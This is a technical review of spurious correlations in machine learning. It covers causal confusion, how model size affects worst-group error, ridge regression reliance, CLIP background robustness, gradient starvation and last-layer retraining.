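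They believe that most datasets labelled by people are fully informative, since the person looks at the digit and ignores its colour. They make an exception for blurred objects, where the annotator may also rely on the background. Puli and colleagues similarly treat Waterbirds and CelebA as tasks where the bird's body or the visible hair colour determines the label. If so, the optimal predictor for Waterbirds ignores the background, and any reliance on it by ResNet50 must come from the limited training data or from the way gradient descent fits the network to that data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, make the same point about earlier theoretical work, much of which assumed partially informative core features.

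In many important tasks, the input doesn't fully determine the answer. Today's scan doesn't determine which patients will have a stroke, and the beginning of a sentence doesn't determine its next word, which language models are trained to predict. Even human labels can depend on a spurious feature. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) trained models to detect toxic comments and treated identity words, such as "gay" or "black", as spurious features. They found that annotators had marked some harmless statements of identity as toxic, and that some comments are toxic when they concern one identity but not another. A model that can't use the identity words must lose some accuracy on such labels, and they conclude that extra unlabelled data cannot recover it.

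### Does removing a spurious feature lower accuracy?

In the worked example, removing the background lowers accuracy on the training distribution by ten percentage points at any sample size. Khani and Liang cite noisy core features as one known reason for such a loss. Their main result is that when a model has more parameters than training examples, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the feature adds no information.

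Khani and Liang's simplest case has two core features, z₁ and z₂. The target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, so s is redundant. There is a single training example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and a target of 2. Many sets of weights fit it exactly, and they consider the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent finds in this setting. Without s, the model predicts 2z₁ and ignores z₂, which was 0 in training. With s, it divides the weight equally between z₁ and s and predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The spurious feature therefore determines how z₂ affects the prediction, which the training example leaves open. The result is exactly right if α = 2 but worse than ignoring z₂ if α = −2.

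They then trained a small network on 1,000 labelled portraits to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with an earrings label as an extra input. Removing the earrings label lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both lipstick and earrings, but rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people wearing only earrings. In a similar task with pairs of digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

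To test whether a feature carries information that the other inputs lack, one can train models with and without it on increasingly large datasets and compare their accuracy on ordinary test data. If the accuracy gap closes, the feature was compensating for limited data. If the gap levels off above zero, the feature probably does carry such information, although a training method that never reaches the optimal predictor could produce the same pattern.

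### The argument that scaling cannot cure causal confusion

In 2022, researchers including David Krueger argued on the Alignment Forum that more data and larger models would not eliminate causal confusion as long as training consists of empirical risk minimization (ERM) on a fixed dataset. In their example, a person tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny, and a model has to predict the purchase from the person's clothing, without data on the weather. On days when the person wears shorts, they buy ice cream with probability 90% if it is sunny and 25% if it is not.

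Let X be wearing shorts, Y buying ice cream and Z sunshine. The optimal prediction for someone in shorts is

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.90 · P(Z=1 | X=1) + 0.25 · P(Z=0 | X=1).

The 2022 post mistakenly uses P(Z) instead of P(Z | X=1). The two differ because sunshine is more common on days when people wear shorts than on days in general. Suppose people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days. In a town where half the days are sunny, the sun is out for 80% of shorts-wearers, so the correct prediction is 77%, but the post's formula gives 57.5%. In a town where one day in 17 is sunny, the sun is out for only 20% of shorts-wearers, so the correct prediction is 38%, but the formula gives 29%.

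The argument still holds after the correction because both formulas depend on the climate. Suppose a model trains on data from both towns, and three quarters of the shorts-wearers come from the sunnier one. It will learn to predict 67%, which is 10 points too low in the sunnier town and 29 points too high in the other. A larger sample with the same mixture gives the same 67%. Including data from the town where the model will be used doesn't fix this either, unless the input reveals which town each example comes from or the training mixture happens to match that town.

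The post's weights are right for predicting who buys ice cream when people choose their own clothes, but not for predicting what happens when someone makes them wear shorts. If everyone had to wear shorts whatever the weather, shorts would no longer indicate sun. In the sunnier town, 57.5% of wearers would then buy ice cream, rather than the 77% a predictive model would give, assuming that the weather is the only common cause. Krueger and his co-authors were concerned about this kind of use. They argued that people would train models on static data and then let them act, and that the models' actions would create situations in which the old associations fail.

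*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that a model trained to copy an expert's actions can perform worse when it has access to more information. It proposed finding the correct causal model through targeted interventions, either by letting the learner act in its environment or by asking the expert what to do.

The mathematics in the 2022 paper is sound once corrected, but it applies to every training method, not just ERM. No function of shorts alone can return 77% in one town and 38% in the other. Ignoring shorts would not give a stable prediction either. If shorts have no effect of their own, people buy ice cream on 57.5% of days in the sunnier town and 29% in the other. The paper acknowledges that a correct causal model may predict poorly here, but defends it as a better guide to decisions. Its stronger conclusion, that ERM can never avoid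 causal confusion without labels for each example's source, holds only if the input contains no adequate substitute for the hidden cause.

### Could a larger model recover the hidden cause?

A reader disputed that requirement in a comment titled *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, pointing out that a deep network can infer unrecorded variables, such as a common cause of shorts, sunscreen and ice cream. One of the post's authors replied that a model trained on static data could hypothesize such a variable but could never know it was correct without labels for the source or data from interventions.

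To predict well, however, the model only needs inputs that reveal the state of the true cause. It doesn't need to know that its variable is that cause. Suppose the model also sees whether the person is carrying sunscreen, which matches the weather 95% of the time and, given the weather, is independent of everything else. For someone with shorts and sunscreen, the correct predictions become 89% in the sunnier town and 79% in the other. The difference between the towns shrinks from 39 points to about 10, and an accurate weather report would remove it. The objection is therefore that the theorem, though correct, doesn't apply to rich inputs. How well this objection holds depends on the task, because the inputs may reveal little about a hidden cause. Another commenter suggested that a language model could learn to estimate how likely a text is to come from Reddit, but doubted that the data would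 usually contain everything needed to correct for a hidden cause.

Yue and colleagues found that larger game-playing models relied more consistently on causal signals. This result fits the objection if the screen shows most of what the human players were reacting to, but the experiments don't test what happens when the input contains no information about the cause. De Haan and colleagues also showed that richer inputs can worsen the problem, since they may contain new spurious features as well as better evidence about the cause.

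Other commenters argued that language models can learn about causes by reading. Their training data contain many explanations of what causes what, along with warnings that correlation is not causation, and predicting such text well requires some grasp of causality. They noted that people also get most of their scientific knowledge from books rather than their own experiments. One of the post's authors agreed that models would probably learn to imitate human discussions of causality, but doubted that they would learn to reason about it robustly or use the knowledge in their internal computations.

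Learning that shorts don't cause ice cream purchases wouldn't change a model's optimal prediction, because shorts would still be evidence of sunshine. One commenter suggested in the models' favour that a model could minimize its loss by learning both the causal relations and the spurious correlations. The causal knowledge could change the model's answer to a different question, such as whether handing out shorts would increase ice cream sales. The objection thus adds a source of information about interventions that the shorts example leaves out.

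Recent evidence suggests that language models struggle to work out causes for themselves. *CausalGame* (2026) tests agents built on language models in games with a hidden mechanism. Even agents that survived well struggled to identify the mechanism, and some of the best runs received no credit for causal reasoning. More computation for reasoning gave no consistent benefit. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest. But the agents had to discover an unfamiliar mechanism, which is harder than recalling a documented one, so the results are stronger evidence against robust causal reasoning than against causal knowledge from text.

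The third objection, that confused patterns compress poorly, fails when the spurious feature carries extra information about the label. A predictor's log loss, measured in bits, is the average length of the shortest code for the labels that can be built from its predictions. In the worked example, predicting from the bird alone gives a code of 0.72 bits per label, and adding the background reduces this to 0.36 bits. For a million photographs, using the background saves about 45 kilobytes, far more than it takes to write down the rule for using it. Dropping the feature improves compression only when the feature is redundant, in which case the optimal predictor doesn't need it.

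The objection is more convincing as a claim about how a model represents the world. Suppose twenty habits, such as wearing shorts and holding barbecues, have sunshine as their only common cause. The habits have 190 pairwise associations, but a model with one hidden variable for sunshine needs only 41 numbers, which are the frequency of sunshine and the probability of each habit with and without it. A learner that compresses well might find this structure, although the same data may also fit other causal structures. It would still use shorts to predict ice cream purchases, because shorts are evidence of sunshine. In a cloudier town it would at first predict too many purchases, but it would have to relearn only one of the 41 numbers, the frequency of sunshine.

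## Do larger models rely more or less on spurious features?

A larger network can represent better ways of recognizing a bird, but it can also memorize more exceptions to a rule based on the background. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested which effect was stronger on CelebA and Waterbirds and found that larger models did worse on the rare groups. Much of the later research on model size responds to this result.

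They divided the loss on each training example by its group's share of the training data, so that all four groups counted equally, rather than using ordinary ERM. A waterbird on land therefore got a weight of about 86. This changes what a perfect learner would do, because the background by itself no longer helps predict the bird when the groups have equal weight.

For CelebA, they trained networks that differed only in width, the number of units per layer, from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomly combined its outputs into 1 to 10,000 new features and trained only a linear classifier on these. The table gives the worst-group error, which is 100% minus the worst-group accuracy.

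| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit all training data | 0% | rises to over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Best small model (90 features) | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Best model that fits all training data | 0% | 42.4% |

Average error fell with model size on both datasets, so choosing a model by average error alone would have favored a large one. The large models classified every blond man and every waterbird on land correctly in training, but made the most errors on these groups in new images. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorizing the minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern in more recent experiments, where models often reached perfect training accuracy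 on minority groups but did poorly on them in validation and test data.

Without upweighting the counterexamples, model size had little effect on error in the rare groups. Worst-group error was above 50% for CelebA networks of every width and about 44% for Waterbirds. In the 2020 experiments, therefore, upweighting helped small models but stopped helping as models grew.

### Counting the examples to memorize

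To find out why larger models can have higher worst-group error, Sagawa and colleagues simulated a dataset of 3,000 examples. Each example had a label of +1 or −1 and a spurious attribute, also +1 or −1, that matched the label in 90% of examples. The model's inputs were 100 core dimensions, each equal to the label plus noise with variance 100, and 100 spurious dimensions, each equal to the attribute plus noise with variance 1. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, and the error levelled off at around 55% in the largest models. When the researchers replaced the spurious dimensions with noise centred on zero, a large model did best, so the harm from size depended on the spurious feature.

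A model that can memorize would rely on the shortcut here because, by a rough count, it leaves fewer examples to memorize. Averaging the 100 core dimensions reduces the noise variance to 1, but the average still has the wrong sign in 16% of examples, so a model that uses only the core feature has to memorize about 476 of the 3,000 examples. The average of the spurious dimensions almost never misidentifies the attribute, so a model that uses only the shortcut has to memorize just the 300 minority examples.

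But why would training favour the solution with less memorization? Sagawa and colleagues answer this in a simpler linear model, in which each example also has a very large number of pure noise features. With enough of them, the noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other. The model can then correct its prediction on one example by adding a multiple of that example's noise to its weights, which hardly affects any other prediction. Each correction makes the weights larger, though, and gradient descent on this kind of loss tends toward the max-margin classifier, which separates all the examples with the smallest weights. If σ² is the squared length of an example's noise vector, the squared size of the weights is

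- at most a + b · (number of minority examples)/σ² for some classifier that uses the shortcut and not the core feature,
- at least c · (number of all examples)/σ² for every classifier that uses the core feature and not the shortcut,

where a, b and c are constants. With a noisy core feature and few enough minority examples, the shortcut needs smaller weights.

The same argument explains why upweighting fails. Once a model can separate all the training examples, gradient descent approaches the same max-margin classifier whatever weights the examples have. A small model can't separate them all, so a misclassified waterbird on land keeps adding 86 times its loss to the total, and the model has to use the bird rather than the background to reduce that loss.

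In the theorem that formalizes this effect, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, while a model without the noise features can stay below 1/4. The theorem requires that at most one in 2,001 examples be a minority example. In Waterbirds about one in twenty is, so the theorem shows that the effect can occur but doesn't predict its size in that dataset.

### When larger models do better

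The simulation has two controls, and each can reverse the effect of model size. The first is the majority share, the fraction of examples in which the attribute matches the label. When this share was only half, large models had a lower worst-group error than every small one. In the count above, a model using the shortcut would then have to memorize 1,500 examples, compared with 476 for a model using the core feature.

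The second control is the ratio of the core feature's noise variance to the spurious feature's, which is 100 in the standard simulation. Sagawa and colleagues lowered it by adding noise to the spurious dimensions, and found that small models did better than large ones only when the ratio was 1 or above. At a ratio of 1, the spurious feature would misclassify about 680 training examples, more than the core feature does. This count is approximate because a real model can combine the two features.

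This explanation fits tasks where the core feature is noisy. It fits Waterbirds less well if the bird's body determines the label, as theoretical work on fully informative features assumes. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that training may sometimes avoid an accurate core feature because it is complicated, not because it is noisy.

If models rely less on the core feature because there are so many majority examples, removing some of those examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded examples until every group was the same size as the smallest one. This left 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 portraits and 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds photographs, less than 5% of each dataset. After this, larger models had lower error than smaller ones, both on average and in the worst group.

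| CelebA model | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Small, all data, rare groups upweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, 3.4% of the data, equal groups | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Largest, all data, ordinary ERM | 4.6% | over 50% |

Upweighting and discarding examples both balance the groups, but only discarding changes which solution needs the least memorization, because the shortcut is wrong half the time in the resulting dataset. The result is also evidence against the idea that more data always helps. Including the 157,000 discarded portraits lowered the average error, but it also increased the advantage of learning the shortcut. A practical limitation of discarding is that someone must first label the spurious feature in every training example.

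### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They used ordinary ERM because they were studying the common case in which the groups are unlabelled. They varied the depth and width of several image networks on Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks, and of the language model BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. Some networks started from random weights and others were *pretrained*, meaning already trained on another, larger dataset.

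Larger models did no worse on the rare groups in any of these settings, and larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. Size had a negligible effect on the CelebA tasks and on networks trained from random weights.

The two studies differ mainly in the training objective. In the 2020 experiments, upweighting gave small models a low worst-group error, but large models had a higher one. Under ERM, small models already do badly on the rare groups, so larger models can't do much worse. When Pham and colleagues repeated the earlier size experiments under ERM, the worst-group error again stayed near 50% for large Waterbirds models, so the studies agree where their designs overlap.

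The studies also increased model size in different ways. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, the image network was fixed, so a larger model had more random combinations of the same information. These make memorization easier without adding information about the bird. A deeper pretrained network may extract better features of birds, which corresponds to lowering the noise in the core feature in the simulation. This would explain why Pham and colleagues saw improvements only with pretraining, though they did not test this. They also trained their networks until training accuracy was at or close to 100%, so their comparison provides little evidence about models too small to memorize the counterexamples.

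A larger model can do no worse than a smaller one and still perform poorly on the worst group. In one summary of results, empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for a method that uses group labels.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested whether balancing the labels changes the effect of model size. For example, this requires equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, but no knowledge of the backgrounds. They fine-tuned pretrained networks of 3.4 million to 101 million parameters to completion on two image and two language datasets. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the rare groups. Worst-group accuracy rose with model size by up to 12 percentage points among models that fit all the training data, and by up to 40 among those that didn't.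 Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, the trend was flat or negative.

Which method of balancing the labels worked depended on the dataset. Giving more weight to the rarer label worked at first on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues believe the network overfits to the few blond men, whose weight in the loss is high. Discarding examples of the more common label avoided the collapse on CelebA, but it did harm on Waterbirds because it removed many of the few landbirds on water.

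LaBonte and colleagues also reran Pham and colleagues' comparison of ResNets. Balancing the labels greatly increased the benefit of size on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend with size. With their newer networks, worst-group accuracy on both datasets kept improving with size well beyond the point where models fit all the training data. The 2020 result therefore doesn't hold for large models in general.

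### A formula for reliance

These experiments change many things at once. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, derive how much a simpler model relies on a spurious feature. Let x be the core feature, s the spurious feature and y the label. To measure the reliance of a model f, they replace the core feature with an independent one x̃, leave the spurious feature in place, and calculate the covariance of the prediction with the original label:

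C = Cov(f(x̃, s), y).

For example, they take a picture of a boat on blue water and replace the boat with a truck. If the model's output still tends toward "boat", the background must be responsible. C is zero for a model that ignores s.

Their labels are a linear function of the core feature plus independent noise, so a perfect learner would ignore the spurious feature. They study *ridge regression*, which minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty, and with more examples than input dimensions, C is zero on average. With the penalty, C is close to

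θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ*.

Here θ* holds the true weights, which are zero for the spurious feature, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs. I is the identity matrix, and P keeps the spurious entries of a vector and sets the rest to zero. The number τ is the effective penalty, which solves

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ].

With a large number n of examples per input dimension, the right-hand side is close to zero and τ is close to λ. With fewer examples, τ is larger than λ, so a shortage of data has the same effect as a stronger penalty.

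Suppose the core and spurious features are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the true weight of the core feature is 1. The formula becomes

C = τρ² / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²).

For ρ = 0.9, C is 0 without a penalty, 0.20 at τ = 0.1 and 0.28 at its peak near τ = 0.44. It falls to 0.07 at τ = 10, where the penalty is so strong that the model's predictions are close to zero. At τ = 0.1, the weights are about 0.73 on the core feature and 0.23 on the spurious one. This reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 0.58 but changes the predictions only a little, because the two features usually agree. The penalty thus spreads weight across correlated features even though only one of them affects the label.

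The covariance of the features also matters. Lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.5 at τ = 0.1 reduces C from 0.20 to 0.03. Keeping ρ at 0.9 but raising the spurious feature's variance from 1 to 4 increases C to 0.26, because a feature that varies more needs a smaller weight to have the same influence. Bombari and Mondelli connect this to the common observation that networks tend to rely on simple features. In a plain blue background, many pixels vary together, which concentrates the variance in a few directions. In their experiments on real pictures of boats and trucks, spreading this variance more evenly reduced reliance on the background.

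They also analyse an overparameterized model that passes the inputs through a layer of p fixed random units and trains only the final weights. If p is much larger than n, its predictions are nearly the same as those of ridge regression with the penalty

λ̃ = (D/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (D/p) · (λ/μ₁²),

where D is the number of input dimensions, and μ₁² and μ̃² measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the units' response. The first term is positive even if λ is zero. An overparameterized model can therefore rely on a spurious feature that plain linear regression would ignore. In a simulation with 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, a standard nonlinear unit gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance. An almost linear one gave 0.005 and almost no reliance.

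The first term does not depend on p, so enlarging an already very large model of this kind would barely change its reliance on the spurious feature. This matches the flat trend that Pham and colleagues found for networks trained from random weights, although those networks also learn their features. The first term shrinks as n grows, so more data would reduce the reliance. This supports the optimistic claim for the case where the core feature contains all the available information about the label.

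Regularization seems to have opposite effects in the two theories. In the 2020 experiments, a strong penalty on the weights reduced the worst-group error of large models, but only when counterexamples were upweighted and the penalty kept the models from memorizing them. In ridge regression without upweighting, a moderate penalty creates reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data doesn't remove this reliance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under their assumptions and with enough data, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty.

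### Larger image models trained on web data

More recent comparisons use CLIP models, which learn from the web to match images with captions. They can classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "A photo of a flamingo". In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst. That model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

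They then tested other CLIP models. The models in the table were all trained on LAION2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, and are listed from smallest to largest. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| CLIP model | Accuracy, easy backgrounds | Accuracy, hard backgrounds | Drop (points) | Errors on hard ÷ errors on easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
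| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the smaller drop that larger models are more robust. But the larger models make fewer errors on both kinds of background, and a hard background still nearly doubles the error rate. Larger models recognize animals better, but it is unclear from these figures whether they depend less on the background.

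Increasing the training set from 400 million to about two billion images from a similar source reduced the drop for ViT-B/16 only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. For ViT-L/14, replacing the two billion images with a more carefully selected set of about one billion reduced the drop from 16.0 to 9.4 points.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, question whether the drop measures reliance on backgrounds. They located the image regions behind each prediction of ViT-B/16 and found that the proportion of background-driven errors was nearly the same in the easy set (6.2%) and the hard set (7.3%). Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Yet when they used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes on 20 new backgrounds each, accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. Some classes lost over 50% and others almost nothing. Flaws in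 the edited images may explain some of this loss. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, found that removing everything but the object from an image improved accuracy on several tests, including the animal photographs, as long as the procedure picked the right object.

Another way to test for a shortcut is to show the model images that contain the spurious feature but not the object. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing these images from real members of the class. They were also better at rejecting images of unrelated classes, so this too may reflect a general improvement in recognition. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), an earlier test of many ImageNet models, found that more accurate models tended to be less vulnerable to spurious features. Pretraining on a larger dataset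 helped, but further training on the smaller one reversed part of the gain.

### What flexibility contributes

The optimistic claim depends on a flexible learner using its capacity to find the core features. A model too small to represent the shape of a bill can't stop using the lake to classify birds, however many counterexamples it sees. A larger model can represent that shape, but it can also more easily memorize the 56 waterbirds on land instead of learning what they share with other waterbirds.

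Making a model larger is therefore most likely to reduce its reliance on spurious features when the larger model also has better core features, which pretraining appears to provide, or when there are too many counterexamples to memorize easily.

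## Does training erase a spurious feature or only reduce its weight?

People who say that a network has discarded a spurious feature can mean three things. The network may *ignore* the feature, so that changing it never changes the output. It may *down-weight* the feature, so that changing it affects the output less than before. Or training may have *erased* the feature, so that nobody can recover it from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input).

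In most image classifiers, many layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each label. If some of the numbers track the background and the final layer gives them a weight of zero, the network ignores the background without erasing it. Researchers test for erasure by training a new linear classifier to predict the background from the same numbers. If it succeeds, the background is *decodable*. Worst-group accuracy can't show whether the background is decodable, because it depends only on the network's outputs.

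### Simple features come first

Gradient descent tends to learn simple features before complicated ones, which is called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) demonstrated an extreme case with artificial data. A single threshold on one input coordinate separated the two classes. Several other coordinates also predicted the class, but the classes alternated across five bands of values in each, so a classifier needed several thresholds to use one.

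To find out which coordinates the trained networks used, they randomized some of them in the test data. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple coordinate was randomized, but they still separated the classes perfectly when all the complex ones were. This happened with three types of network, and increasing the number of complex coordinates didn't change it. In natural images, it is harder to say which feature is simpler. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because "feature" had no rigorous definition, and they provide one for networks with one hidden layer.

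Once a network has learned a simple feature, it may get too little training signal to learn others. With the log loss, the gradient from each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At the start of training, p is about 0.5. If a shortcut raises p to 0.99, the gradient from that example shrinks by a factor of fifty for every feature the network has not yet learned. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

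Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, illustrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. The natural boundary between the classes was a curve. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned the curve. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes by a narrow margin, the network used only that coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Neither longer training, a different optimizer nor several standard forms of regularization made the network learn the curve.

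They define starvation formally. If s_i is the strength of feature i in the data and z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

meaning that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. They prove that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker in a simplified, linearized network. They also point out that starvation can help, because it keeps a network from overfitting to weak features if the dominant one still holds in use.

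### Learning both features from unlimited data

Counterexamples work against starvation because p is low and the gradient is large when the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how these effects balance, using tasks where they controlled both the complexity of each feature and the strength of the correlation.

Each input is a string of values, all +1 or −1. In a typical task, the label equals the core feature, which is the product of ten of these values. The spurious feature is the product of four others and matches the label with probability λ, for example 0.9. These products, called parities, become much harder to learn as they include more values. Other tasks use "staircase" functions, which combine x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so that a network can learn them one step at a time.

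These tasks are informative partly because the core feature determines the label completely, so the Bayes-optimal predictor ignores the spurious one. In the main experiments, the 100-hidden-unit network also trained on new examples at every step, so it could not memorize the counterexamples.

The network took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation (λ) was stronger. The delay was small until λ reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The network still eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99.

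A short calculation from their theory explains part of the delay. A network that has learned only the shortcut gives the shortcut's label a probability of λ. The value of 1 − p is then 1 − λ on majority examples and λ on counterexamples, so the average gradient toward the core feature is proportional to λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ. Without a correlation it would be 1/2. The shortcut therefore multiplies the gradient by

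4λ(1 − λ),

which is 0.96 at λ = 0.6, 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99.

With a limited dataset, the spurious correlation causes a lasting loss of accuracy instead of only delaying learning. On a hard staircase task with 60,000 examples and λ = 0.9, a network reached 78% accuracy on balanced test data, compared with 88% for a network trained without the correlation. So the third step of the optimistic claim, that gradient descent reaches the ideal predictor, held for the network's decisions when data and training time were unlimited, but not when they were scarce.

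### What remains after the core feature is learned

Networks could learn the core feature without erasing the spurious one. When the correlation was strong (high λ), Qiu and colleagues could still decode the spurious feature after long training, with or without a penalty on the weights. The spurious feature faded as the network learned the core one only when the correlation was weak, at around λ = 0.6.

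The two features also occupied largely separate units. When the researchers refitted the last layer of a network trained on Waterbirds to predict the bird, 135 units in that layer had substantial weight. When they refitted it to predict the background, 72 did, and only 6 units were in both sets. The CelebA network showed a similar separation.

Their theory suggests why the spurious units keep some influence. Suppose the core units add γ_c to the log-odds of the correct label, and the spurious units add γ_s when the spurious feature agrees with the label and subtract it otherwise. The expected loss is

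L = −λ ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) ln φ(γ_c − γ_s),

where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. If the network has learned nothing about the core feature, the best γ_s is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), or 2.20 at λ = 0.9. Qiu and colleagues write that γ_s goes to zero as γ_c grows without limit. Minimizing the formula for ever larger γ_c gives a different limit, half the initial value, or 1.10. The core feature's contribution keeps growing, so the spurious feature stops deciding any predictions, but it still affects confidence. At γ_c = 5, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.2% on majority examples and 2.0% on counterexamples. Nagarajan and colleagues analysed a related lag in how gradient descent abandons a shortcut, which they call statistical skew.

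In these tasks, training reduces the weight of the spurious feature relative to the core one, sometimes until the model nearly ignores it, but erases it only when the correlation is weak. Results on natural images are mixed. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov and colleagues measured how well they could decode the spurious feature before and after training on each dataset. Gender became less decodable in many networks trained on CelebA, while the decodability of the background in Waterbirds showed no consistent trend. After training on Waterbirds, a linear classifier could still identify the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, roughly as well as another could identify the bird.

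The order of learning also matters for methods that try to remove shortcuts without knowing what they are. Many of these methods train a network briefly, treat the examples it gets wrong as counterexamples, and give them more weight in a second round of training. This assumes that the network learns the shortcut before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that in the staircase tasks the network learned both at once. On the hard staircase task and a difficult image task, the methods identified the counterexamples poorly, and the second round did not improve worst-group accuracy.

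### Retraining only the last layer

If a network contains both features, new weights in the last layer should be enough to make it rely on the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks by ordinary ERM, then replaced only the last layer, fitting the new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group.

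The experiments used two image datasets and two language datasets. In MultiNLI, the spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "never", which often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, the spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
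|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These worst-group results are close to those of group DRO, which reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Group DRO trains the entire network to reduce the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example. Average accuracy falls after retraining because the background no longer helps on the majority examples.

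Izmailov and colleagues tested whether group DRO learns better features than ERM or only weights them better. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ERM. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, it was 90% for group DRO and 91.1% for ERM, so group DRO's advantage came almost entirely from the last layer. On all six of their datasets, no specialized method kept an advantage of more than one or two percentage points after retraining.

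In the Qiu experiments, retraining worked by cutting the weights on the spurious units. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight was 1.53 for core units and 0.97 for spurious units. Retraining on balanced data reduced these averages to 0.57 and 0.01.

### Was the core feature learned, or was it already there?

The recovery shows that information about the core feature was present but underused. In a separate test that supports this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

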